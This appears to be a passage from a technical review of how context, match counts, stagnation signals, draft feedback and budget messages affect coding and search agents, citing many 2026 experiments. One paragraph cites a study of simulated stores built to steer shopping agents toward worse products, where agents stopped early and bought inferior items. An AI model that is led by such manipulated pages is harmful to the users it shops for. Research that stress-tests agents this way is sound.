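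On this measure, returning results every time is better than using any of these thresholds. However, the measure doesn't count the resources an agent uses on an irrelevant seed, which the random seeds in the other experiment suggest can be considerable.

### Effects on repairs

Finding the right file is only part of fixing a bug. *CodeScout* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) measured repairs directly on SWE-bench Verified. The prompt also listed the names of the files, classes and functions to edit, but not their code. These names came either from a search model the researchers had trained or from the accepted fix.

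| Model | Locations in the prompt | Solved | Steps | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | None | 45.2% | 51.0 | 1,597,000 |
| | From the search model | 46.0% | 48.1 | 1,512,000 |
| | Correct | 52.0% | 46.7 | 1,359,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 13.4% | 16.1 | 344,000 |
| | From the search model | 17.2% | 13.9 | 284,000 |
| | Correct | 19.6% | 16.4 | 328,000 |

Giving the coding models the correct locations raised accuracy by six to seven points and reduced input for both. Input per solved task fell by 26% for the larger model. The search model's locations raised the larger model's accuracy by less than one point, which could easily be chance. Both coding models are small open models, and a stronger agent might need less help finding the code.

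Sutawika and colleagues found savings while the caching experiments by Yang and colleagues found higher costs, possibly because a list of names is far shorter than the code it refers to. The package of retrieved code in Yang and colleagues' experiments showed three functions in full and listed the locations of seven more. Agents working without the package never displayed 80% of its contents, so most of the added text was code they would not have read on their own. Yang and colleagues calculate that sending only the list of locations would be cheaper in 91–97% of runs and save a quarter of the cost, with cached input at a tenth of the full price. The package's effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent, at −1.9 points on one set of tasks and +3.8 on another.

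Location may not be what agents lack most. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, added five kinds of correct information to the first prompt, one at a time, and told the agent to trust it. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two harder benchmarks, the place to edit helped less than any of the following:

- a test that reproduces the bug;
- the chain of function calls that leads to the faulty code;
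- the functions that the correct fix calls.

Only a list of existing tests that must still pass helped less. On SWE-bench Verified, the place to edit helped second most, after the reproduction test. Agents given all five kinds of information solved at least 97% of tasks.

This affects what a coverage message should count. An agent that has seen all of a gold context from *ContextBench* would have the code to edit and the code the fix depends on, but not the reproduction test, which had the largest effect. That test also shows what the fix has to do, which a vague bug report may not.

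### How much of each file to show

Most lines in a relevant file are usually irrelevant to the task. In Qin and Xie's benchmark, the median relevant file has 515 lines, and the marked evidence takes up a median of 27 lines, or 4.7% of its file, so it is unclear whether an agent should be given whole files at the start.

Sam-Bodden tested this on 70 multi-file tasks where the location of the code to edit was already known. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the bug report and the code, and wrote a patch without reading anything else or running tests. It could revise an edit only if the edit failed to match the file. One version of the context contained every file that the accepted fix changes, in full. Another kept only the functions and classes to edit and the code outside any function. A third also included an outline of the omitted code.

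| Context | Solved | Context tokens per task | Context tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 of 70 | 25,400 | 93,700 |
| Code to edit, with an outline of the rest | 23 of 70 | 8,600 | 26,300 |
| Code to edit only | 25 of 70 | 6,900 | 19,300 |

Whole files required almost five times as many tokens per solved task as the code to edit alone. Most of that difference arises because whole files are 3.7 times as long. The rest arises because the model solved 19 tasks with whole files and 25 with only the code to edit, a difference that is less certain. When Sam-Bodden repeated the code-only test with identical inputs and the model's randomness setting at zero, the model solved 23 tasks instead of 25, and the outcome changed on six of the 70.

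The comparison also gives the shorter versions an advantage that no working system could match. They contain the functions that the accepted fix changes, so they show the model where in each file to edit, whereas a model given whole files has to find those places itself. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of a precise location and a shorter text.

Replacing code with a shorter prose description works badly. Sam-Bodden asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 45 questions about how 15 classes behave. It answered 27 correctly when given the source code and four when given a summary. The summary score was the same whether Sonnet or a model with 3 billion parameters wrote the summary.

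*Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that cutting tokens from within lines of code can make the supplied files less useful. GPT-5.6 attempted 300 recent issues, again writing one patch without exploring. It solved 49.3% when given the files to edit, 43.7% when given files it had chosen itself, and 8.7% when given no source code. Deleting a fifth of the tokens from every line of the files it had chosen lowered its rate by 9.7 points. An edit has to quote the lines it replaces, so patches based on damaged lines often failed to apply. Removing whole lines from the same files did not measurably lower the rate. A shortened seed should therefore leave out whole lines or functions and keep the remaining code exact.

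### Removing the files during the run

The context a coding agent is given at the start, or seed, keeps adding to the cost of a run after the agent has found the code it needs. *CodeNib* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested removing the seed partway through a run, using 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 and a limit of $1 per run. Agents with no seed solved 66 tasks. Those given results from a BM25 search solved 63, those given a map of the repository solved 56, and those given results from an embedding search solved 69. When the harness removed the embedding results after the agent first read a file, agents solved 79.

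The removal helped agents finish. They submitted a patch on 98 tasks, compared with 81 for agents with no seed. In both groups, 81% of the patches were correct. The shorter input left money for more turns. Consistent with this, when Yu and colleagues doubled the spending limit on a subset of 108 tasks, the advantage narrowed to 50 solved tasks against 46.

The group with the removed seed solved 22 tasks that the group with no seed did not, while the reverse was true of nine tasks. That split would be unusual if the methods were equally good. But most of the gain came from two of the 11 projects, and after allowing for similarity among tasks from the same project, the interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 17. The $1 limit also excludes the cost of preparing the search. Preparation took an average of 149 seconds per task, almost as long as the agent's run, though a developer who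 works repeatedly on one project could reuse much of it.

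## Telling a search agent how many documents match

A search engine can report how many documents match a query without showing any of them. The count takes up a few tokens, while the files in the seed experiments took up thousands. The count may also be all the agent needs to decide what to do next. If a query matches 9,000 documents, the agent should narrow it, whatever those documents contain.

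Most search agents receive text with every search. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* examined the text that two such agents had accumulated in their input by the end of a run on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Documents that annotators had not marked as evidence made up 74% of the text for an agent with BM25 search and 52% for an agent that searched the files with terminal commands. Text from these documents may sometimes have been useful, for example by suggesting a new search term, but the model had to process it again on later turns.

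### Narrowing a search by its counts

INDEXACT, the search system from the same paper, returns text only when the agent asks for it. The agent works with sets of documents, starting from the whole collection, and has five main kinds of operation:

- Filtering keeps the documents in a set that meet a condition, such as containing a word, an exact phrase or two words close together.
- Combining takes two sets and returns the documents in both, in either, or in one but not the other.
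- Counting reports how many documents in a set meet a condition, without creating a new set.
- Ranking puts a set in order of likely relevance and removes nothing.
- Reading returns text, either a whole document or a passage around a chosen word.

Filtering a set of documents by a condition produces a new set containing only the documents that meet it. The agent receives a label for the new set and the number of documents in it. The old set remains available, so the agent can go back and try another condition.

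Suppose a user asks which engineer, once a competitive rower, chaired the inquiry into a railway bridge's collapse in a flood. The search might go as follows (the counts are invented).

| Step | Operation | Result | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filter the collection for "bridge" (set A) | 9,400 | The set is far too large to read. |
| 2 | Filter A for "railway bridge" and "flood" (set B) | 212 | The new conditions removed 98% of the set, but it is still large. |
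| 3 | Count documents in B with "collapse" | 9 | This is surprisingly few. |
| 4 | Count documents in B with "collapse" or "collapsed" | 64 | The previous condition was too narrow. |
| 5 | Filter the collection for "engineer" and "rower" (set C) | 57 | The other half of the question also has candidates. |
| 6 | Find the documents in both B and C | 0 | The two halves may be in separate documents. |
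| 7 | Filter B for "inquiry" and either form of "collapse" (set D) | 6 | The set is small enough to read. |
| 8 | Read around "inquiry" in D | Text | A passage names the chairman as Halloran. |
| 9 | Filter C for "Halloran" | 1 | One document may confirm that he rowed. |

The count in step 3 is low because INDEXACT matches exact word forms, so a search for "collapse" misses "collapsed". In step 6, an agent that saw only the zero might conclude that the collection lacks the answer, but this agent still has both sets and can search each separately. It reads nothing until step 8. It still has to read the last document, because a count shows only that certain words occur, not what the document says about them.

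If the system reported only "empty" or "not empty", every search and count in the table except step 6 would return "not empty". The agent could not tell 9,400 documents from six, or see that adding "collapsed" had raised the count sevenfold.

### What the exact numbers added

The paper tested the value of exact counts by changing the feedback but not the operations. One version replaced every count with "empty" or "not empty". Another kept the counts and added a preview (short excerpts from up to five documents) whenever the agent filtered or combined sets. The agent attempted the same 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with each version, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model.

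| Feedback | Accuracy | Evidence coverage | Average history per call | Source tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 74.0% | 63.9% | 15,107 tokens | 30,800 |
| Empty or not empty | 62.0% | 55.9% | 14,492 tokens | 35,200 |
| Exact counts and previews | 70.0% | 52.5% | 14,842 tokens | 32,000 |

Evidence coverage is the share of marked evidence documents from which the agent saw any text. Source tokens are the tokens of document text that the tools returned per question. With exact counts alone, the agent averaged 42.9 model calls per question.

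The "empty or not empty" version is close to a placebo, since its messages arrived at the same moments and in the same place as the exact counts. But the instructions might explain part of the 12-point difference in accuracy. They told the agent that operations return exact counts and to use them as feedback, and they apparently didn't change when the counts were removed.

A 12-point difference on 100 questions is suggestive but not firm. The paper reports no repeated runs or intervals for it. If the two groups of runs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −1 to +25 points. Because both versions attempted the same questions, the strength of the evidence depends on how often they disagreed:

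- If they disagreed on 20 questions and exact counts won 16 of them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.
- If they disagreed on 40 and exact counts won 26, it would occur about 8% of the time.

The score with exact counts doesn't appear to be a lucky draw, at least, since INDEXACT scored 73.5% on all 830 questions.

Agents given exact counts also read 12.5% less. Without counts, an agent may have to open documents to find out whether a set is worth narrowing, or page through the set to estimate its size, and both add source tokens. The counts may therefore have improved accuracy and reduced reading in the same way, by helping the agent avoid reading too early.

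But this reduction probably saved little money. The average history per call was 4% longer with exact counts, because the agent accumulated more commands and other non-document text. At the paper's price of $0.20 per million uncached input tokens, reading 4,400 fewer source tokens initially saves less than a tenth of a cent per question. The higher accuracy matters more, because if it is real, exact counts lower the cost per correct answer unless they make each run at least 19% more expensive.

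### Counts and the rest of the interface

INDEXACT differs from ordinary search in much more than its counts, and the paper also tested versions with other parts removed one at a time. These versions kept exact counts and used the same 100 questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Evidence coverage | Model calls | Average history per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 74.0% | 63.9% | 42.9 | 15,107 tokens |
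| No reuse of earlier sets | 66.0% | 58.4% | 42.2 | 14,365 tokens |
| No combining of sets | 62.0% | 53.1% | 54.9 | 16,946 tokens |
| No phrase or nearness conditions | 70.0% | 59.1% | 44.3 | 14,907 tokens |

Removing the ability to combine sets lowered accuracy by 12 points, as much as removing the numbers did, even though the agent could still get the same documents with a longer filter. For example, filtering the whole collection for "railway bridge" and "rower" together gives the same result as filtering for each and taking the overlap. But the agent would have had to write the longer filter from scratch. It made 28% more calls and still found less evidence. Multiplying calls by average history suggests that it processed about 930,000 tokens of history per question, compared with 650,000 for the complete system.

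No version removed both counts and set operations, so their separate effects can't be added together. The effects probably depend on each other, because a count is more useful when the agent can return to an earlier set after a bad step, and an overlap is more useful when the agent can see its size.

Comparing INDEXACT with other systems gives a rough idea of how much the exact counts contribute. On all 830 questions, an ordinary BM25 agent using the same model scored 30.5%, 43 points below INDEXACT. INDEXACT without exact counts scored 62% on the smaller sample, so most of its advantage over ordinary search comes from something else. But it would probably not have come first without the counts, since the terminal-command agent scored 63% on the full benchmark and the best competing system scored 69.4%.

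### Previews and early answers

With previews, the agent made fewer model calls and saw less of the evidence. The paper suggests that an excerpt containing a promising clue encouraged the agent to commit to an answer before checking the question's other conditions. In the bridge example, a preview at step 2 might mention an engineer who investigated a flooded railway bridge, and the agent could submit his name without checking whether he rowed.

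The accuracy result is weak evidence for this explanation, because a 4-point loss on 100 questions could easily be chance. The coverage result is stronger evidence. Agents with previews had coverage 11 points lower, even though previews count toward coverage and so gave them credit for documents they had not chosen to open. But both results are averages, so they don't establish whether the runs that ended early were the ones that went wrong. An agent that stops early with the right answer saves money without losing accuracy.

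The previews were also worse than a normal search engine's. To avoid ranking the documents for the agent, the experimenters previewed them in a fixed order unrelated to relevance. At step 2, the agent would have seen excerpts from five more or less arbitrary documents out of 212.

*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) also found that agents answer from excerpts. Its agent had separate tools for searching, browsing excerpts and opening documents, and it could often answer without opening a document. With GPT-5.5, the agent saw excerpts from 74% of the evidence documents, opened or cited 59%, and answered 83.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. A strong model can therefore answer from excerpts and still achieve high accuracy.

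Strong models can also stop searching too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in simulated stores designed to steer them toward worse products. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product, although a better one was available further down. Agents often declared that they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs.

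Whether previews help depends partly on what they replace. *SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed an agent short previews of ten search results and let it choose which to open. Across six sets of questions about Wikipedia, its accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 37.5% for an agent that received the top three results in full. The agent with previews opened 3.1 documents per question, while the other received 7.7. The agent with previews also searched less often and was more accurate than an agent that chose how many top results to read.

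SEEDS overstates its savings because it leaves the previews out of its count of document tokens. Ten previews of about 60 tokens in each of two searches add 1,200 tokens per question, more than the roughly 740 tokens of document text that SEEDS saved compared with the agent that chose how many results to read. The Wikipedia passages averaged about 165 tokens, too short for previews to reduce the total. BrowseComp-Plus documents average more than 5,000 words, so avoiding one unnecessary reading there can save more tokens than many previews add.

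### Whether agents act on a count

All of the INDEXACT results come from GPT-5.4 nano, and a different model might make more or less use of the numbers. The best evidence on this comes from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match. The agent should open the second one or ask which is meant. The experiment varied what the search returned and measured how often agents acted without doing either, across 16 such tasks.

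| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Many of the earlier models did not act on the count, although most of these could report it correctly when asked. The three newest models opened the second record every time. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%.

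In the INDEXACT experiment, GPT-5.4 nano ran at high reasoning effort and was explicitly told to use counts, which probably helped. Newer models may need less prompting to act on a count, but they might also search better without one, so their gain could be smaller than 12 points.

A count was more effective when it contradicted what the user had said about the record the agent was about to change. When a user asked an agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, a count of one item stopped the earlier models about as often as a listing of that item (they acted in 28% and 29% of runs, respectively). But in the reservation tasks, a count of two became less effective when the user said that only one record matched. The 18 earlier models that reliably acted when there was only one match acted despite the count in 78% of runs, up from 65% without the user's claim. The models seem to have checked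 the user's claim about the record they were about to change, but relied on the claim about records they had not seen.

### Other uses of counts, and misleading zeros

A program can also use counts without showing them to an agent. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), Yang, Han and colleagues had a language model suggest extra search terms. A fixed rule then discarded any term that appeared in no document or in too many. Across ten benchmarks, the system's top ten results contained an average of 69% of the relevant documents, compared with 53% for plain BM25. But a model had also added search terms to the documents, so we can't attribute the improvement to the counts alone.

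*FieldGuide* (Hagar, 2026) gave an agent an overview of a document collection, with its topics and the number of documents in each, before the agent read anything. Across five journalism tasks with 38 police documents, this agent used 27% fewer tokens than one that worked directly with the files. But it used more tokens on three of the five tasks, and human raters scored the quality of its news story ideas at 2.7 out of 5, against 3.6 for the agent with the files. The lower score is weak evidence, with only one run per task, but it fits a plausible drawback of selective reading: an agent that reads only what it set out to find is less likely to notice something unexpected.

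A count of zero is the most likely to mislead an agent, because it can mean that the collection lacks the information or that the query was badly worded. *ScalableRAG* (2026), another document-search system, tells its agent that "0 matches usually means your pattern is wrong, not the data" and requires it to try at least three different search strategies before concluding that something is absent.

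Empty results are common when agents write precise queries. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37–54% of its agent's searches matched nothing at first. Its system then returns documents that meet only some of the conditions, so the agent doesn't need another turn to reword the query. INDEXACT lets the agent decide how to loosen the query, and the agent can test each condition separately to find the one that removed every document.

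## Telling a research agent that its search has stalled

A match count describes one query, but it doesn't show whether the search as a whole is still finding anything new. An agent can send one reasonable query after another and keep getting documents it has already seen. A harness can detect this without knowing the answer by comparing each set of results with the earlier ones.

### How much searching is wasted

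In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026), Soudani, Lingg and colleagues followed seven research agents, which search repeatedly to answer a hard question or write a report. On the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, they asked each agent for its current answer after every search, in a side branch that did not affect the run. Most agents came close to their final accuracy well before they stopped, but two, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR, kept improving gradually.

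*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) measured unnecessary searches by Search-R1, an agent trained to search. On 200 questions, 27% of its searches came when it could already have answered correctly. On 60 questions the extra searches were merely wasted, but on ten the agent went from a correct answer to a wrong one. An oracle that stopped each run at the best moment raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%. That figure is probably too high, because it also counts early answers that were lucky guesses.

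### Four signals

Soudani and colleagues compute four signals after each search:

- **Document novelty** is the share of the documents just returned that no earlier search had returned.
- **Query similarity** compares the latest query with the one before it. An embedding model turns each query into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity is close to 1 when two queries mean nearly the same thing.
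- **Aspect coverage** is the share of the question's requirements that the search has met. A language model scores each requirement as 1 if the documents cover it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all, and the signal is the average.
- **Question similarity** compares the latest query with the user's question. A very low value suggests that the agent has drifted off the subject.

Suppose an agent is answering the railway bridge question from the previous section, which asks for the engineer and former rower who chaired the inquiry. Each search returns five documents, labeled here by letter. The query vectors in this example have three numbers, for bridges, inquiries and rowing, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. Each vector has a length of about 1, so the similarity of two queries is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For the first two queries, the similarity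 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

| Search | Query | Vector | Documents | Novelty | Query similarity | Aspect coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | railway bridge collapse flood | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | A B C D E | 1.0 | – | 0.38 |
| 2 | railway bridge collapse inquiry | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | A B C F G | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 3 | chairman of bridge inquiry | (0.4, 0.92, 0) | A B C F G | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
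| 4 | bridge collapse inquiry chairman | (0.7, 0.71, 0) | A B D F G | 0 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 5 | engineer obituary champion rower | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | H I J K L | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Halloran rower bridge inquiry | (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | A F H I J | 0 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The agent has stalled by search 4. Two searches in a row have returned nothing new, and the queries are nearly identical. The agent has found information about the collapse and the inquiry but not about the chairman or his rowing.

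### From signals to an action

The controller is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a long prompt. After each search, it receives the signals' current and recent values and its own earlier decisions, then chooses to continue, intervene or stop. The prompt has no numerical thresholds. Novelty has the highest priority, and the controller should intervene when novelty has stayed low over recent searches, especially if the queries are similar and some aspects are still uncovered. In the example, it should intervene after search 4.

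To intervene, the system prompts Sonnet to explain why the search is stuck and to write a very different query, such as the one in search 5. The system then runs the query and adds the explanation, query and results to the agent's history, formatted as one of the agent's own steps. If the controller stops the search instead, the agent has to answer with what it has found so far.

Under the prompt's instructions, the controller should stop a search only when it has found almost nothing new over many turns, despite several interventions. Full coverage doesn't justify stopping while novelty is high, so the controller should let the agent continue after search 5. But in published examples, it acted sooner than these instructions suggest. It intervened in one run after the second search, when novelty was 0.4, and stopped another after a single search with no new documents.

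The agent never receives the four numbers, so the experiment tests a controller that can redirect or end a run. Soudani and colleagues did not test sending the agent a message such as "Your last two searches found nothing new," which would cost much less.

### Accuracy, searches and cost

The table gives the results on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. ReAct and WebWeaver used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other agents used open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

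| Agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Searches alone | Searches with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
| Tongyi-DR | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |

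On average, accuracy rose by 3.2 points and the number of searches fell by 14, or 31%. The accuracy gain was statistically significant for four of the seven agents. Tongyi-DR accounts for nearly half of each improvement.

The controller reduced searches less consistently on the other two collections, which have no short answers to grade. On NeuCLIR, a set of 74 complex topics, five of the seven agents searched more with the controller. AgentCPM-Explore halved its searches there, but its evidence coverage fell from 52.1% to 42.5%. On LegalSearch, a private set of 100 legal queries, evidence coverage rose for all seven agents, and four of them searched less.

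Soudani and colleagues report that the controller adds about 10% to the agent's running time, but they give no token counts or prices. The controller could add more than 10% to the cost, because it mostly reads text, and a model reads text much faster than it writes it.

A rough estimate for ReAct, which uses the same model as the controller, assumes that a run starts with 3,000 tokens, each search returns 2,500 tokens of text, and the agent writes 400 tokens per turn. With the price ratios from the earlier 40-turn example, cutting the run from 35 searches to 25 saves the equivalent of 135,000 uncached input tokens, or 39% of the agent's bill. The controller can use the equivalent of about 5,400 tokens on each of the 25 turns before it cancels the saving. Scoring aspect coverage would take about 3,500 of these if the model reads the new text once and writes 200 tokens. The rest must cover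 the decision and any new queries, so the net saving could be small. If the agent uses a small, cheap model, a controller that runs on Sonnet could cost more than it saves.

### What the signals contributed

Soudani and colleagues also ran the controller with different sets of signals. The table shows their BrowseComp-Plus results, averaged over the seven agents. Every version of the controller also received question similarity.

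| Signals given to the controller | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 31.2% | 44.4 |
| Query similarity | 34.3% | 41.6 |
| Novelty | 31.5% | 23.8 |
| Novelty and query similarity | 33.6% | 28.0 |
| Aspect coverage and query similarity | 28.0% | 15.1 |
| All of these | 34.5% | 30.5 |

The controller produced almost all of the accuracy gain when it used query similarity alone, but it saved few searches. Using novelty alone nearly halved the number of searches and kept accuracy about the same as with no controller. Novelty therefore seems mainly useful for saving searches, while the accuracy gain probably comes from redirecting the agent to a new query. Aspect coverage was harmful without novelty, apparently because the controller stopped as soon as the requirements looked covered.

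BrowseComp-Plus questions state their requirements. On the other two collections, a language model had to list the requirements, and including the aspect coverage signal often made the results worse. On LegalSearch, for example, Tongyi-DR's evidence coverage was 56.5% without the signal and 49.7% with it. Soudani and colleagues left the signal out of their main results for those two collections, so those results may be slightly better than a developer should expect on a new collection.

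None of these versions removes all the signals. A controller that read the history without any signals, or intervened at random moments, might have done as well, since a fresh query from a second model could help at almost any point. The agents built on small models also received queries from a stronger model, but that can't fully explain the gains, because the two agents that already used Sonnet gained about 3.5 points each.

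Soudani and colleagues also found that novelty was the best predictor of whether a search returned a new relevant document. This is partly true by definition, because a search that returns no new documents cannot return a new relevant one.

### Stopping too early and too late

For one BrowseComp-Plus question, Tongyi-DR had to identify a short film about a bullied high-school student. Without the controller, it correctly answered "Lipstick" after 37 turns. With the controller, it found the film by turn 8. On turn 13 it searched once more to check that the director had made no other film on the subject. Only one of the five results was new, and the controller stopped the run. The agent's final response never named the film, so it was marked wrong.

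The controller can also prolong a run. On another question, which described an actor through several clues, Tongyi-DR correctly answered "Edward Norton" after 32 turns without the controller and 63 with it. In the longer run, an intervention helped the agent identify the actor by about turn 29, but the agent then tried to confirm where a director had gone to university, which no document in the collection recorded. The controller kept suggesting new approaches for about 30 turns before it ended the search.

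Of all the BrowseComp-Plus runs that the controller stopped, 35% retrieved more relevant documents than the same agent did without the controller, and 18% retrieved fewer. Some of these differences would appear between any two runs of the same agent, so the 18% doesn't measure how often stopping did harm.

### What novelty cannot show

New documents may be irrelevant. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent looking for a short Colorado trail with a structure from the 1800s. The agent assumed the trail was near Denver, but it is near Grand Junction, on the other side of the state. The agent made 25 searches, trying libraries, historical societies and hiking groups. Some searches returned pages it had not seen before, including one about library book bikes. A novelty signal would have counted those pages as progress. Query similarity would have caught part of the problem,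 since eight of the queries were exact repeats.

Documents the agent has already retrieved can also be useful. In the bridge example, search 6 has a novelty of zero, but its purpose is to check that Halloran chaired the right inquiry, so it succeeds if the same documents confirm this. The value of such checking depends on the task. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a casual conversation justifies stopping early, while a medical diagnosis can justify a long search if it makes an error less likely.

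However, extra searches often fail to find what is missing. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a system that checks claims against a store of documents. The first search missed part of the available evidence for 19 claims about Wikipedia content, and follow-up searches found the rest for at most three of them.

Novelty also doesn't show when an agent is stopping too soon, because its last search may well have returned new documents. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) instead checks whether the retrieved sentences support each fact the answer requires. Given the correct list of facts, this method cut a small agent's searches by 20–45% on three sets of questions and changed accuracy by −0.9 to +1.5 points. The savings were smaller when a model inferred the list from the question.

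A larger agent, by contrast, stopped too early on 511 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. It had not yet found support for all of those facts. When Roh and Han made it continue, its accuracy on those questions rose from 16% to 32%. They again used the correct list, so this is an oracle result.

### Letting the agent ask

CAFE lets the agent decide when to request feedback. Under its prompt, the agent can do so when its search is "getting stuck, becoming repetitive, failing to find useful evidence" or when it has little confidence in its next step. The same model then acts as critic, reading the history and writing a short correction without solving the task. In the trail example, the CAFE agent noticed after one search that it had misread the results and asked for feedback. The critic pointed it back to the Colorado locations in those results and told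 it to search for them together with the trail's features, and the next search found the trail.

That run and the 25-search run came from differently trained versions of the model, so the feedback alone does not explain the difference. Liu and colleagues first trained the model, which has 7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 failed runs that a stronger model had repaired by inserting a request, a correction and a successful continuation. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it when to ask. For each question, the model made eight attempts, and the reward was

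reward = correct answer (1 or 0) + 0.5 × gap, if the attempt requested feedback,

minus a small penalty for repeated requests. The gap is the success rate of the attempts that requested feedback minus that of the attempts that did not. If four of five attempts with feedback succeeded and one of three without it did, the gap is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, and each attempt that asked receives an extra 0.23. This is an imperfect measure of usefulness. An agent may ask mainly when it is already in trouble, in which case attempts with feedback could fail more often even if the feedback helps.

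Finally, they trained the critic to prefer corrections from successful runs over those from similar runs that failed, and they alternated the two kinds of training five times. The model then answered an average of 52.5% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. On BrowseComp-Plus the scores were closer, at 7.7% and 6.8%.

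Both versions could request feedback, so these figures don't compare feedback with no feedback. Liu and colleagues tested the content of the feedback better by keeping the final agent and changing only the critic. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the benchmark used for training, the agent answered 80.6% of the questions correctly with the critic from before reinforcement learning and 84.0% with the final critic. Better advice therefore seems to have helped, although a difference of 17 questions in 500 is modest. Liu and colleagues don't report the final agent's accuracy with feedback switched off, or how many tokens the critic used.

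### Feedback between drafts

An agent that writes a long report can also receive feedback after finishing a draft. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, tested this on 50 research tasks, each with a list of criteria written by experts. A judge model graded the first draft against the criteria. Another model, instructed not to give the missing facts, looked for patterns in the results and wrote advice about the research process, such as using quarterly company filings instead of annual summaries. The agent then researched the question again and rewrote the whole report.

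In the control condition, the agent received only the instruction "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." Scores are out of 100.

| Model | First draft | Revised after the control message | Revised after feedback | Revised again after new feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

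After one round of feedback, scores were 9 to 13 points higher than after the control message. With the control message, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched more than they had for the first draft, but they didn't direct the extra searches at the gaps.

This feedback is close to an oracle signal, because the model that wrote it had seen how the draft scored on the same criteria that determined the final score. A working system would probably give less accurate advice and produce smaller gains.

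Even with this advantage, the revisions lost some of what the drafts had got right. In the first revision after feedback, the agents met 35–40% of the criteria they had previously missed but lost 13–17% of those they had met. In the second revision, GPT-4.1 gained 219 criteria and lost 281, so its score fell. GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its earlier citations, so it had in effect started again. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% and lost only 9% of the criteria it had met.

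The failures were worst when the agent could not find the information requested in the feedback. In a task on the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, GPT-4.1 followed the advice to use quarterly filings but reported that an essential figure was unavailable. It also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one, and its score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

A revision after feedback cost 28–36% more than the first draft, so the two together cost about 2.3 times as much as a single draft. Compared with a revision after the control message, it cost 24% more for GPT-4.1-mini and 19% more for GPT-4.1, but 15% less for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Much of the expense comes from repeating the whole research process. An agent that could edit one part of a report without changing the rest might avoid that expense and many of the losses, but none of the systems in the experiment worked that way.

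## Showing an agent its remaining budget

A harness can show an agent how much of its budget remains and let the agent decide when to stop searching, instead of leaving that decision to a controller as in the previous section. The count is easy to get right because the harness already needs it to enforce the limit, but its effect on the agent is harder to predict. The agent may keep searching when it has 90 of 100 searches left and answer with what it has when only two remain.

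### Budget Tracker

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested a signal of this kind called Budget Tracker. The main experiments used agents that search the web and open pages, with separate limits on searches and page visits. After every tool result, the harness adds a short message with the number of each used and remaining. Each query counts as one search, even if the agent sends several at once.

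At the start of the run, the agent also receives a guideline for using the counts.

| Budget left | Searches at a time | Pages at a time | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | Up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries | 1–2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 search or page, only if essential | | Answer, or write "None" |

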